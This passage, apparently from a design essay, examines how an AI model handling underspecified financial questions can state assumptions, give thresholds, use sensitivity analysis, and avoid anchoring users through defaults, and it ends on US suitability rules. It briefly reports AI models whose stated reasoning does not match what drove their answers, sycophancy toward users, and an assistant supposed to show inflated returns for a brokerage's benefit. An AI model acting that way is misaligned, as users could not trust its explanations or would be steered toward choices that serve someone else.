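Letting users tap an answer saves them typing. This may be why Zheng and colleagues' participants found the questions so easy, but the experiment had no version with typed answers. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* recommends yes-or-no questions to reduce mental effort. On Bing, questions with two options got slightly fewer clicks than questions with three to five, perhaps because two options often left out what the person wanted. An "other" option would help in those cases, though any list can influence the answer.

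A skip button lets users decide whether a question is worth their time. CAIJ's *What are clarification questions for?*, a help page for a legal research tool in Quebec, tells users they can skip its questions if their request is already precise enough. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that web searchers can also ignore a question and go straight to the results, whereas a voice assistant has to choose between asking and answering. But a bad question can still do harm when users can skip it. The people who searched for Bellevue could ignore the question about a New York hospital, and poor questions still lowered their satisfaction.

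The assistant can also answer first and ask afterwards, but people may miss the question. In the second Wayfinding study, the assistant gave long answers with questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues then put the questions consistently at the end or in a separate column. Six people preferred the separate column, and four preferred everything in one column.

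An assistant that answers first should therefore keep the answer short and put the question where the user will see it.

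## Showing assumptions and how the advice changes with them

An assistant can show its assumptions in a single line or give the user a whole model with adjustable numbers. Most of the techniques in between come from sensitivity analysis, which varies the parameters to see whether and how the recommendation changes.

Suppose the assistant's best guesses for the user with $10,000 are a debt rate of 12% and an investment return of 6%. Over one year, paying off the debt saves $1,200 and investing earns $600, so paying off is $600 better. Leaving out tax and risk,

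advantage of paying off = $10,000 × (debt rate − return)

### Stated assumptions

The shortest technique is to state the assumption with the advice, as in "Assuming your debt costs about 12% a year, pay it off." Giving a number matters because users can compare 12% with the rate on their last account statement, whereas "assuming high-interest debt" leaves them to guess what counts as high.

The assistant should also make clear what a number measures. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a test of AI models on underspecified financial questions, scores the basis each answer states, because a figure can be correct under one reading of a question but wrong under the one the user meant. For example, a 6% return is only about 4% after 2% inflation. A user with a 5% loan who reads "assuming a 4% return" would repay the loan. But the loan's rate isn't adjusted for inflation, so the user should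 compare it with the 6% return, which makes investing the better choice.

### Threshold values

A conditional answer shows the user when a different value would change the advice, which a stated assumption alone does not. It gives the threshold, as in "Pay off the debt if it costs more than 6% a year. Otherwise, invest." As with the two apartments, the threshold is the point where the options are equal. If the investment returns 6% a year, the threshold is a debt interest rate of 6%.

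Doctors have used this method since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease has to be before treatment makes sense if no further tests are available. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation, which compares the expected utility of treating with that of not treating. If B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't, the two are equal when the probability of disease is

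H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says this threshold depends on how ill the patient is and how clinicians and informed patients weigh the risks and benefits. So a probability threshold can depend on a value judgment. Likewise, the 6% threshold for debt suits only a user who doesn't mind risk.

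Thresholds are especially useful when advice depends on a forecast. If the user's debt charges 12% interest, the assistant can tell them that investing would have to return more than 12% to beat paying off the debt. The user can see that this is a lot to hope for without making their own forecast.

A conditional answer becomes unwieldy as parameters are added, since five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, instructs models to give all possible interpretations and to separate the preconditions of each from its answer. That separation is worth copying, but someone asking what to do with $10,000 only needs to know which conditions would change the action, so the assistant should merge branches that lead to the same one.

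### One-way analysis and tornado charts

To find out which parameters could change its advice, the assistant can use one-way analysis, varying one parameter at a time and holding the others at its best guesses. As the debt rate goes from 4% to 20%, the advantage of paying off the debt goes from −$200 to +$1,400. As the return goes from 4% to 8%, the advantage falls only from +$800 to +$400. Over these ranges, only the debt rate changes which option is best, so the assistant should ask about it or give the threshold. For the return, stating the assumption is enough.

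A tornado chart shows the same analysis for many parameters. Each parameter gets a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top, so the chart narrows towards the bottom like a tornado. The table below lists the bars for the debt example, with three more parameters added. The base case has no tax and no fee for early repayment.

| Parameter | Range | Advantage of paying off | Length of bar | Does the best option change? |
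|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt rate | 4% to 20% | −$200 to +$1,400 | $1,600 | Yes, at 6% |
| Time | One to two years | +$600 to +$1,308 | $708 | No |
| Investment return | 4% to 8% | +$800 to +$400 | $400 | No |
| Early repayment fee | $0 to $300 | +$600 to +$300 | $300 | No |
| Tax on the return | 0% to 25% | +$600 to +$750 | $150 | No |

O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important*, a chapter from a book for managers, recommends these charts for deciding which disagreements are worth discussing. If one partner expects a return of 5% and the other expects 8%, they don't need to settle the argument before paying off a debt at 12% interest.

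However, the longest bars don't always matter most to the advice. Time has the second-longest bar here but never changes the advice. For a recommendation, the assistant should first check whether a bar crosses zero. Some decision-analysis software marks the crossing point on the bar, as TreeAge's *24.4 Tornado diagrams outputs* explains. The assistant could also use a spiderplot, which draws a line for each parameter. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* notes that a spiderplot has room for fewer parameters but shows how far each one must move to reach the break-even point. Here, the debt rate would have to halve or the return would have to double.

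Few people want a chart in the middle of a chat, and an assistant can explain in two sentences how its advice depends on its assumptions: "The interest rate on your debt matters most, and I'd change my advice if it were below about 6%. Fees and taxes probably wouldn't change my advice."

The result also depends on the range chosen for each assumption. An average return between 4% and 8% is plausible, but shares could easily lose 20% or gain 25% in a single year. With that wider range, the advantage of paying off the debt runs from +$3,200 to −$1,300, and the return has the longest bar by far. The narrow range is right for deciding which option is better on average, and the wide one for warning the user how badly the year could go. An assistant that shows only the narrow range makes investing look much safer than it is.

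### When several parameters change

One-way analysis can miss a change in the advice that occurs only when two parameters change together. A two-way analysis varies both at once, as in this table of the advantage of paying off a debt.

| Debt rate | Return of 4% | Return of 6% | Return of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$100 | −$100 | −$300 |
| 7% | +$300 | +$100 | −$100 |
| 12% | +$800 | +$600 | +$400 |
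| 20% | +$1,600 | +$1,400 | +$1,200 |

The assumed return doesn't affect the advice in the bottom two rows, but it does for a debt at 5% or 7%, and many car loans have rates in that range. If the user replies that the rate is 7%, the assistant should repeat the analysis, because the advice now depends on the return.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that scientists often make this mistake. They calculate that, with ten parameters, changing one at a time leaves over 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. They accept the method only for models proven to be linear, in which the effects add up. The debt formula is linear, so a careful reader could work out that a debt rate of 7% removes $500 of the advantage and a return of 8% removes another $200, which turns +$600 into −$100. But if the chart has a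 separate bar for each parameter, readers have to do that addition themselves.

Some parameters also tend to move together. Suppose a user has a variable-rate loan at 7% and could put the money in a savings account at 5%. Paying off the loan would leave the user $200 better off. In a one-way analysis, which changes one rate at a time, a two-point change in either rate could reduce that advantage to zero or raise it to $400. But both rates tend to follow the central bank's, and if both rise by two points the advantage is still $200, so the one-way analysis exaggerates the uncertainty.

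Varying one parameter at a time can also hide combined risks. A recession may lower share prices and leave the user unemployed in the same year, so that they have to sell at a loss to pay the rent. A chart with separate bars for investment returns and income doesn't show this. The assistant can instead describe a scenario that changes several parameters at once: "If you lost your job in a downturn, you'd want this money in cash."

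### Interactive models

An interactive model lets the user change the inputs and see the result immediately. *The New York Times* has a well-known one for deciding whether to rent or buy a home. As NGPF's *Interactive* (2016) describes it, the user adjusts the home price, the length of stay, the mortgage, taxes, maintenance and several other inputs. Each input has a graph, and a steeper graph means that the input has a larger effect. The model gives its result as a threshold rent, in a sentence that begins "If you can rent a similar home for less than…"

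This design shows the user how the result changes as each input varies alone, and recalculates it for any combination they choose. But each input added to make the model fit more people gives the user another number to check. According to Inman's *New York Times raises the bar on rent vs buy calculators* (2014), this calculator even included the renter's broker's fee and security deposit, and was apparently the only one that did.

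An AI assistant can write a small model of this kind for a decision that no existing calculator covers. The user can edit the model's inputs but probably not its structure. In the debt example, the user could move every slider without learning that the model covers only one year, or that they could split the money between the two options.

### When showing is better than asking

Showing is usually better when the missing parameter is a forecast, because a range or threshold lets the user see how much the advice depends on the prediction.

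Showing how the advice changes also works well when the people affected disagree about a value judgment. A couple may be divided over whether to lend part of the $10,000 to a sister who is struggling. The assistant can show what each choice would cost them, so they can discuss it using those numbers. If it asked what they want instead, one of them would have to answer for both.

Showing how the advice changes also protects privacy. A person asking about a medicine can read "If you might be pregnant, check with a pharmacist first" and follow it without telling the assistant whether they are pregnant. If the assistant had asked, they would have had to disclose a pregnancy or lie about it.

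Finally, stating the threshold helps users who need to revisit the decision later. Someone with a variable-rate loan at 5% can invest this year and switch to repaying the loan if the rate rises above the threshold. If the assistant had only recommended investing, the user might not have known when that advice went out of date. The assistant should also mention that the threshold depends on the return the user could get elsewhere, which may change too.

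If the user can find the interest rate on their debt in a few seconds and plans to act today, the assistant should ask for it rather than show how the advice changes with the rate. Answering a question is quicker for the user than reading several conditional paragraphs, and it removes the risk of following the wrong one.

### Patient decision aids

The largest body of evidence on showing people their options comes from medicine. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could include general information.

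People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, based on 21 trials. The review rates the first two results as highly certain and the third as moderately certain. Using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by only about a minute and a half.

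Decision aids did not reduce regret, but regret is a poor test of a decision because patients rarely find out how the other option would have gone. Some aids also do much less than average. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a separate review, found a possible gain in knowledge but no apparent effect on whether men were screened or discussed screening with a doctor. *Parental involvement in neonatal decision-making* reports that staff often hand these tools over without explanation or time for questions, or rarely use them.

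Because a decision aid combines several things, these trials can't show whether patients benefit from the facts or from seeing how the best option depends on their values. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) examined the second part separately by reviewing randomized trials of 43 methods for clarifying values, such as ranking what matters or listing pros and cons. It excluded studies that tested a method only as part of a whole decision aid. Methods that required people to do something, such as fill in a worksheet, lowered the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by four percentage points.

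The best results came from multicriteria decision analysis, in which people indicate how much each feature matters to them and a model calculates how well each option fits. The apartment example worked this way, splitting the weight between commute and space. This is encouraging for AI assistants because computers can easily do the calculation, which people find hard. But the four-point improvement is modest, and experts had usually spent months preparing the options and facts for a single decision. An assistant has to prepare its own immediately, and an error in the facts would make the calculated fit unreliable.

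### Retirement calculators

Retirement calculators are closer to the kind of model an assistant might build for a user. In *Are Retirement Planning Tools Substitutes or Complements to Financial Capability?*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 5,426 employees of a US government agency access to one of two versions of a calculator. In both versions, employees entered their salary, savings and plans and received a target retirement income. Only the full version converted their savings into a retirement income, showed the gap between this income and the target, and let them move a slider to see how larger contributions would close the gap.

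Among the 48% who opened the tool, those with the full version contributed $174 a year more, an increase of about 2.5%. This effect was $328 a year larger for each one-standard-deviation increase in financial literacy. People who already saved more were also more likely to open the tool, so the people who benefited most from seeing the numbers seem to have been those who needed less help.

The experiment measured the effect of seeing the projection and how it changes with contributions. It doesn't show whether editing assumptions helps, because both versions let users change the assumptions about inflation, pay and investment returns. The researchers also randomly set the starting return assumption to 5% or 8% and found no significant difference in saving.

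Other studies are less favorable. Goda and colleagues cite work in South Africa and Chile in which calculators had negligible effects. *Motivated Saving* (Smyrnis, Bateman and colleagues, 2021) summarizes field studies from several countries as showing modest short-term increases in saving and none later. Higher saving is also only a rough measure of success, because someone with expensive card debt might do better to save less for retirement until they clear it.

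How a calculator displays uncertainty may matter less than designers hope. *Learning from the lab*, from the Center for Advanced Hindsight, describes an experiment in which people judged how well prepared someone was for retirement. When they saw the savings run down over time, they rated the better-prepared case higher and may have rated the worse-prepared one lower. Showing several estimates instead of one had no discernible effect. A range may give people nothing to act on if both ends lead to the same recommendation.

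### Editable assumptions in AI tools

Researchers have also built AI tools that list their assumptions and let users edit them. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes two early examples. The researchers first watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT and found that 36 of their 301 prompts corrected an assumption. They then built the two tools. One went step by step, showing a few assumptions and the matching code each time. The other listed all the assumptions at the start, organized by data column, followed by a plan and then the code.

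Eighteen people used both tools and an ordinary chat version. Each task contained two traps. For example, a request for the top-rated Nivea products would go wrong if the AI missed some of the company's sub-brands. People felt more in control with the editable assumptions and found it easier to check and correct the analysis, but they were no faster and no more successful. They declared a task finished when it still had an error 13 times with the chat version, 10 times with the full list and 8 times with the step-by-step tool. These differences could be due to chance.

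The full list also overwhelmed people, and one participant complained that some of its assumptions were irrelevant to the task. Several participants wanted to see a result before correcting anything, which is a good reason to give the advice before the assumptions.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline. Its system, Hippo, displays an AI model's reasoning as a tree that users can edit, and pauses when it needs information from them. Sixteen people compared it with a version that showed the reasoning as ordinary editable text. They were more aware of the model's assumptions with Hippo (6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.7) and more confident in their own decision (6.1, compared with 5.1). They were not significantly more satisfied with the answer.

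People seldom edited the tree unless Hippo asked them to. In the text version, only four of the 16 added experiences or opinions of their own, and one said they knew they could edit but not where to start. An assistant that lists its assumptions and waits for corrections may get very few. It would probably do better to ask about a specific assumption: "The part I'm least sure of is your interest rate. Is 12% about right?" But too many of these checks can make people doubt the assistant. After several, one participant "just felt that the model is not that good."

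Greater transparency can also make people warier without improving what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI's answer about research papers with the evidence for it. People trusted the AI less, but the study suggests the effort of using the interface may have kept them from revising the text more.

### How showing fails

The most common failure is a long list of caveats. The assistant can use sensitivity analysis to shorten it, dropping every assumption whose plausible values all lead to the same advice.

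An assistant may disclose trivial assumptions and leave out a decisive one. The employer in Goda and colleagues' study matched employees' pension contributions in full up to 3% of pay, and at 50 cents on the dollar for the next 2%. An employee earning $60,000 who had been contributing nothing could put in $3,000 and receive another $2,400. Using that $3,000 to pay off card debt at 20% would save $600 in a year. In 2015, about half of federal employees weren't contributing enough to get the full match. If an assistant tells such an employee its assumptions about inflation, tax and returns but never mentions the match, it will seem thorough and still give poor advice.

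Sensitivity analysis can't catch this error, since it varies only the parameters already in the model. Before it answers, the assistant needs to check separately for facts or options that would make the advice badly wrong. If it finds one, a short conditional sentence is enough: "If your employer matches pension contributions, get the full match first."

Users may also be unable to judge an assumption they can see. Someone who doesn't know what a "real return" is can't tell whether 4% is reasonable, and the results on financial literacy suggest that such users gain least from a calculator. The assistant can often ask about something they recognize instead. Someone who has never looked at their interest rate can probably still say whether the debt is a credit card or a car loan. If the user can't assess a parameter in any form, the assistant should choose a sensible value and take responsibility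 for it, because inviting the user to check it wouldn't help.

The last failure is that the assumptions an assistant states may differ from the ones that shaped its answer. Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw a simple version of this, in which the model sometimes wrote code that didn't reflect users' edits to an assumption.

Models' statements about their assumptions carry some information. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models what they inferred about people who had written in with personal problems. "Seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the replies. The researchers then trained probes to find the parts of the models' activations that corresponded to such assumptions. Altering those parts changed how readily the models sided with the user, mostly in the expected direction, though the assumption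 that the user wanted objectivity had the opposite effect.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their answers help, on average, to predict what the models will do in related cases, but that some explanations misled every AI model that used them for prediction. *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable relationship between how often models are right and how far their stated reasoning governs their answers, so a model that answers well may still give explanations that can't be trusted.

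Developers can test whether the advice depends on a stated assumption by changing that assumption and checking whether the advice changes as it should. If the assistant says it assumed a 12% debt rate, replacing 12% with 4% should change the advice from "pay it off" to "invest". For numerical decisions, the assistant can also run the comparison in code, using the same values it shows the user. The $600 advantage is then calculated from the 12% and 6% rates, although the model still chooses which options to compare.

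## How defaults and suggested values influence the user

When an assistant writes "assuming a 6% return", the user can check that number, but seeing it can also change what the user does and believes.

A suggested value, such as 6%, may act as a default, meaning it applies if the user does nothing. A user who doesn't reply gets advice calculated with 6%, whatever they would have said if asked. The value may also act as an anchor. Someone who would have guessed 10% may now think the true figure is closer to 6%, and may still think so the next time they make a decision about money.

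If the user has to type in a number, no value applies automatically, so there is no default effect. But a user who has already seen 6% may still be anchored by it and type something close. If the assistant silently assumes a value, the default effect is complete, because the user can't change a value they don't know about. That value can't anchor them, though, because they never see it.

### How strong defaults are

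The best-known example of a default's influence is retirement saving. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2001 study by Madrian and Shea in which employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement plan when their employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out than when they had to sign up.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 such comparisons, with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or by 27 percentage points in studies of yes-or-no choices. But the results varied widely. Ten comparisons showed no clear effect, and in two, preselecting an option made people less likely to choose it. Defaults had larger effects on purchases than on other decisions.

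Averages like this are too high if researchers publish mainly the experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this, and one of their checks suggested that the missing studies had larger effects, though they advise caution because the results vary so much. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) analyzed a different collection of studies, covering many kinds of nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and prices the same. The category that includes defaults had an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations, but correcting for publication bias reduced this to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, and left it unclear whether there was any average effect.

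Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that the average of such different nudges means little. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues defended the average as useful and pointed out that "no evidence for" an effect is a weaker claim than "evidence against" one.

For someone designing an assistant, how much the effect of defaults varies matters more than its average size. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, offered people free hot chocolate at a university. Everyone took whipped cream when it was included unless they declined it, but 6% did when they had to ask for it. By contrast, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people whether their end-of-life care should aim at comfort or at living as long as possible, and more than three-quarters chose comfort regardless of the form's default answers. That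 result may not hold for everyone, since a study of seriously ill patients filling in real forms found that defaults did change their overall goals.

A preselected investment return is probably closer to the whipped cream, because few users have a firm view about it.

### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people tend to keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And it can become the reference point for judging the alternatives, so that the losses from switching seem larger than the gains. Steffel and colleagues suggest this could happen because people think first of reasons to keep the default, and the reasons that come to mind first count for more.

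To compare these causes, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each was present in each study. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of opting out made no measurable difference, but the studies rarely varied it. Governments sometimes change how much effort is required. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box, but later required a notarized statement.

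Effort is probably the least important reason that defaults influence users of AI assistants, because correcting an assistant takes one short message. However, people rarely edited Hippo's reasoning even when they could. Endorsement, where users treat a default as a recommendation, is probably the most important reason, because they came for advice.

A user who takes a default as a recommendation is less obviously making a mistake. *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. The experiments found that policymakers can reveal their attitudes through the default they choose, and that people take the default as the recommended action. An employee who knows little about pensions and supposes that the company picked a sensible plan is using the evidence available. A user who accepts an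 assistant's suggested 6% may be reasoning the same way, and may well end up with a better number than their own guess.

This defense works only if somebody chose the value carefully, and a language model's value may simply come from its training data. The user sees "assuming 6%" either way. An assistant can reduce the confusion by saying where the number came from, since "6% is a cautious long-run estimate" and "I've used 6% to keep the arithmetic simple" deserve different amounts of trust. People seem to consider the source when they know it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

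### How a number changes an estimate

The classic anchoring result shows that a number can influence people's estimates even when they have no reason to think it comes from an expert or has any bearing on the answer. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

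Later research has supported the basic finding. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring "one of the most robust and widely replicated findings" about human decisions and cites reviews from 2011 and 2022. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which even experienced legal professionals adjusted criminal sentences toward random numbers, which in one experiment they produced themselves by tossing two dice.

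Anchors affect tastes as well as estimates. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programs, with systems that predict how much a person will like something. The system's prediction pulled people's own ratings toward it, and the ratings moved in proportion to how far the researchers shifted the prediction.

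This is harder to defend as a sensible use of advice, since viewers should know better than the system whether they enjoyed a program. It also creates a problem for any system that learns from the answers. If an assistant shows 6% and the user replies "sounds about right", the assistant may save a memory that the user expects 6%, when it has mostly recorded its own suggestion.

A suggested value can change a decision even if it only partly shifts the user's estimate. Suppose a user has a loan at 5% and would guess that investments return 4%, so they would repay the loan. Suppose also that seeing a suggested return moves their estimate 40% of the way toward it. If the assistant shows 6%, their estimate rises to 4.8% and they still repay the loan, but if it shows 8%, their estimate rises to 5.6% and they invest instead. Any value above 6.5% would lead them to invest, and both 6% and 8% are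 fairly ordinary assumptions. A brokerage that offers its own assistant would have an incentive to show 8%.

### Estimates that come from AI

In recent experiments, numbers suggested by an AI system influenced people's judgments in a similar way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate. In their final answers, they gave a weight of 0.57 to their own initial estimate and 0.41 to the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

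The study treats this as anchoring, but a weight of 0.41 doesn't show that the experts were wrong to adjust their estimates. If the AI is about as accurate as the expert, a good estimate is close to the average of the two. The increase under time pressure is more worrying, because hurrying the expert doesn't make the AI more accurate, though it may make the expert's own judgment less reliable.

Time pressure seems to strengthen defaults too. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found across four experiments that short decision times increased the advantage of defaults that commit people to an action. This is a problem for assistants because a user in a hurry is also the least willing to answer a question.

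The confidence an assistant expresses can have a similar influence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people made decisions with an AI that stated how confident it was. Their confidence in their own judgment moved toward the AI's, regardless of how accurate they were, and some of the change remained when they went back to deciding alone. If an assistant says "I'm 90% sure you should pay off the debt," the user may also become more confident in their next financial decision, which the assistant may know nothing about.

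Users can also influence the assistant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* gave an AI decision model called Jev the total from two dice and then a shoplifting case, and Jev's answers shifted in the same direction as those of human professionals. A user who mentions that a friend earned 12% last year may lead the assistant to assume too high a return, and then take that assumption as independent confirmation.

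### Does it help to tell people?

An assistant that states an assumption discloses it to the user. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that defaults "typically work best in the dark", which would mean that disclosing a default weakens its influence. Several experiments have tested this by telling people about a default.

Besides the question about overall goals, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to accept or decline five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, in case they became too ill to decide. Each person's form had either the comfort options or the life-prolonging options already selected. Some participants learned beforehand that their form would have preselected answers and that other people's forms had the opposite ones. The rest learned this only after completing the form. Everyone then answered again on a form with nothing selected.

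The table gives the average share of answers that favored comfort.

| | Comfort preselected | Life-prolonging treatment preselected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, for people who had no warning the first time | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning may have helped partly because it told people that the preselected answers were not a recommendation, but more than half of the difference remained. The last row is the most troubling for an assistant, because people no longer had a default to accept and had to enter new answers, yet many apparently kept the preferences that the first form had given them. However, the choices were hypothetical, and with a warning the difference was statistically clear for only one of the five treatments and for the average of all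 five.

Steffel and colleagues told people how a default was meant to influence them and found that it still did. In one experiment, 363 students decided what to share on an imaginary social network. They shared more when the form had everything selected than when it had nothing selected, and the explanation made no difference. It also made no difference when real money was involved. Online workers completed an average of 9.6 paid surveys when the full set was preselected and 7.0 when they had to add the extra ones. Among hot chocolate drinkers who saw a sign explaining the default, 90% took cream when it was included, compared with 2% when it was not.

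According to Steffel and colleagues, people can't correct for a default because they don't know how it affects their thinking. Disclosing the default did, however, change their opinion of whoever set it. In The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact*, the researchers explain that disclosure can improve a company's reputation with customers even when the default serves the company. A company could therefore earn users' trust by disclosing an assumption that still influences them.

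*Transparency effects on policy compliance* describes the results of these two studies, and of a 2018 study by Bruns and colleagues, as mainly null. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) later combined 23 publications, mostly about defaults, in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*. Disclosed nudges worked slightly better than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage may not be real, because different corrections for publication bias gave estimates from −0.09 to 0.40, and only two of the experiments took place outside a laboratory or an online study. Still, these results give little sign that disclosing a default reliably weakens it.

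Anchors seem equally hard to counteract. Steffel and colleagues cite experiments in which a number influenced people who knew it was irrelevant, and others in which it influenced people who knew that someone was using it to manipulate them.

When an assistant states an assumption, it usually discloses less than the experimenters did, because it gives the value without saying that the value may influence the user. Disclosure works much better for facts the user can check, such as the rate on a loan, than for forecasts or preferences the user had no view on.

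### Ways to reduce the influence

The simplest remedy is to ask before showing a number. If a couple wants help with a wedding budget, the assistant should ask what they are comfortable spending before it mentions what other couples spend. This adds a question, and some users won't have an answer. Asking first makes less sense for a forecast such as an investment return. It also gives only partial protection. The pathologists made their own initial judgments and still moved a long way toward the AI's.

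When asking isn't worthwhile, the assistant can at least show the number it assumed after the explanation. In an experiment with 289 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found that a number influenced estimates more when it was shown before the background information than after. The reported size of the effect doesn't match the study's own averages, so only the direction of the result is usable. Users in a hurry want the answer first, so the assistant can open with "pay off the debt" and give the assumed return after the explanation.

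An assistant can also give a range or several scenarios. "Between 4% and 8%" shows the uncertainty that "6%" hides. But a range or set of scenarios takes longer to read, and a user may just pick the middle. In the retirement experiment mentioned earlier, replacing one estimate with several made no discernible difference to people's judgments, although that experiment didn't measure anchoring.

A threshold value can also act as an anchor. Telling the user that investing would have to return more than 12% invites them to consider whether returns will be higher or lower than that, which is how Tversky and Kahneman introduced their anchors. Someone who knows nothing about investing may conclude that 12% is a normal return. The assistant can guard against this by adding that 12% would be unusually high for a long-run average.

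The assistant can also leave a value blank and require the user to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examined this alternative to defaults in workplace retirement plans. Steffel and colleagues found that default effects shrank when people had to say which option they preferred, as in a forced choice, because they considered the alternatives more evenly. The wording of the question also affects which reasons come to mind. "Why would you prefer to pay off the debt?" prompts reasons for only one option, while "Would you rather pay off the debt or invest, and why?" prompts the user to consider both.

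An active choice takes more effort than the other remedies, and some people will choose badly or give up. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show that the best policy depends on why people keep a default and on whether those who choose for themselves choose well. If people keep the default by mistake, the best policy may be the opposite of what it would be if they kept it because it suits them. This suggests that an assistant should require a choice about whether to lend money to a struggling sister, where only the user can say what matters, but should usually supply a sensible number for the average return on shares, because many users would pick a worse one.

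Much of this evidence comes from forms and signs, which users can't question. A user can ask an assistant why it chose 6%, which might weaken the number's influence or, if the explanation is persuasive, strengthen it. Among remedies tested with AI, the clearest result comes from *As Confidence Aligns*, in which real-time feedback made people's confidence follow the AI's less closely. But someone deciding between paying off a debt and investing may wait years for feedback.

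Testing these remedies on simulated users is much cheaper than testing them on people, but a remedy could succeed in such a test because of how the developer designed it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* measured anchoring in language models under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other design choices to show that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

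## What financial suitability rules require advisers to ask, assume and disclose

Financial regulators already decide what human advisers must ask clients, may assume, and must disclose. Suitability is the legal requirement that financial advice fit the client's circumstances and aims. In the United States and the European Union, it mostly requires firms to ask about these. Since April 2026, the United Kingdom has also let firms make suggestions after asking very little, provided they tell customers which facts the suggestions depend on.

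These rules cover investment recommendations, not all financial advice. They usually don't apply when an adviser tells a client with $10,000 to pay off a credit card, because that isn't recommending an investment. But if the adviser suggests putting the money into a share fund, they have to find out whether the client can afford it, taking any card debt into account.

### The duty to ask in the United States

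Under Rule 2111 of the brokerage regulator FINRA, a broker can recommend an investment only with a reasonable basis to believe that it suits the customer. The broker must first build an "investment profile" of the customer, for which FINRA's *2111. Suitability* lists nine factors: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how quickly the customer may need cash) and risk tolerance. The broker must also consider anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation.

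The profile consists almost entirely of facts and preferences that only the customer can supply. It doesn't include the expected return, because understanding an investment's risks and rewards is the broker's job.

A broker can skip a factor that is irrelevant to the advice, but must document why. In its guidance on the rule, FINRA gives two examples: age is irrelevant when the customer is a company, and liquidity needs are irrelevant when the broker recommends only investments that are easy to sell.

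Some customers refuse to answer a broker's questions, such as what they hold at another firm. FINRA doesn't allow the broker to assume the answer, so a broker can't recommend risky shares on the assumption that the customer has plenty of safe bonds elsewhere. The broker can still make a recommendation if the other information is enough to judge whether it is suitable.

Brokers can normally rely on a customer's answers without investigating further, unless the questions were confusing, the customer shows clear signs of diminished mental capacity, or something else suggests that an answer is wrong.

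Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) standard for brokers who advise retail customers. This newer standard now covers most advice to ordinary investors and keeps the duty to learn about the customer. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the standard lists similar factors but adds marital status and explicitly names debts. If a firm can't get enough information despite reasonable efforts, the SEC's staff believe it should generally decline to give advice until it has enough.

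The staff also expect firms to compare reasonable alternatives before recommending one, and to update a customer's profile when they have reason to think it is out of date, for example after a divorce or the birth of a child. An assistant that relies on a saved memory of someone's finances can also be using old information, but it usually has no duty to check it.

### The duty to ask in Europe
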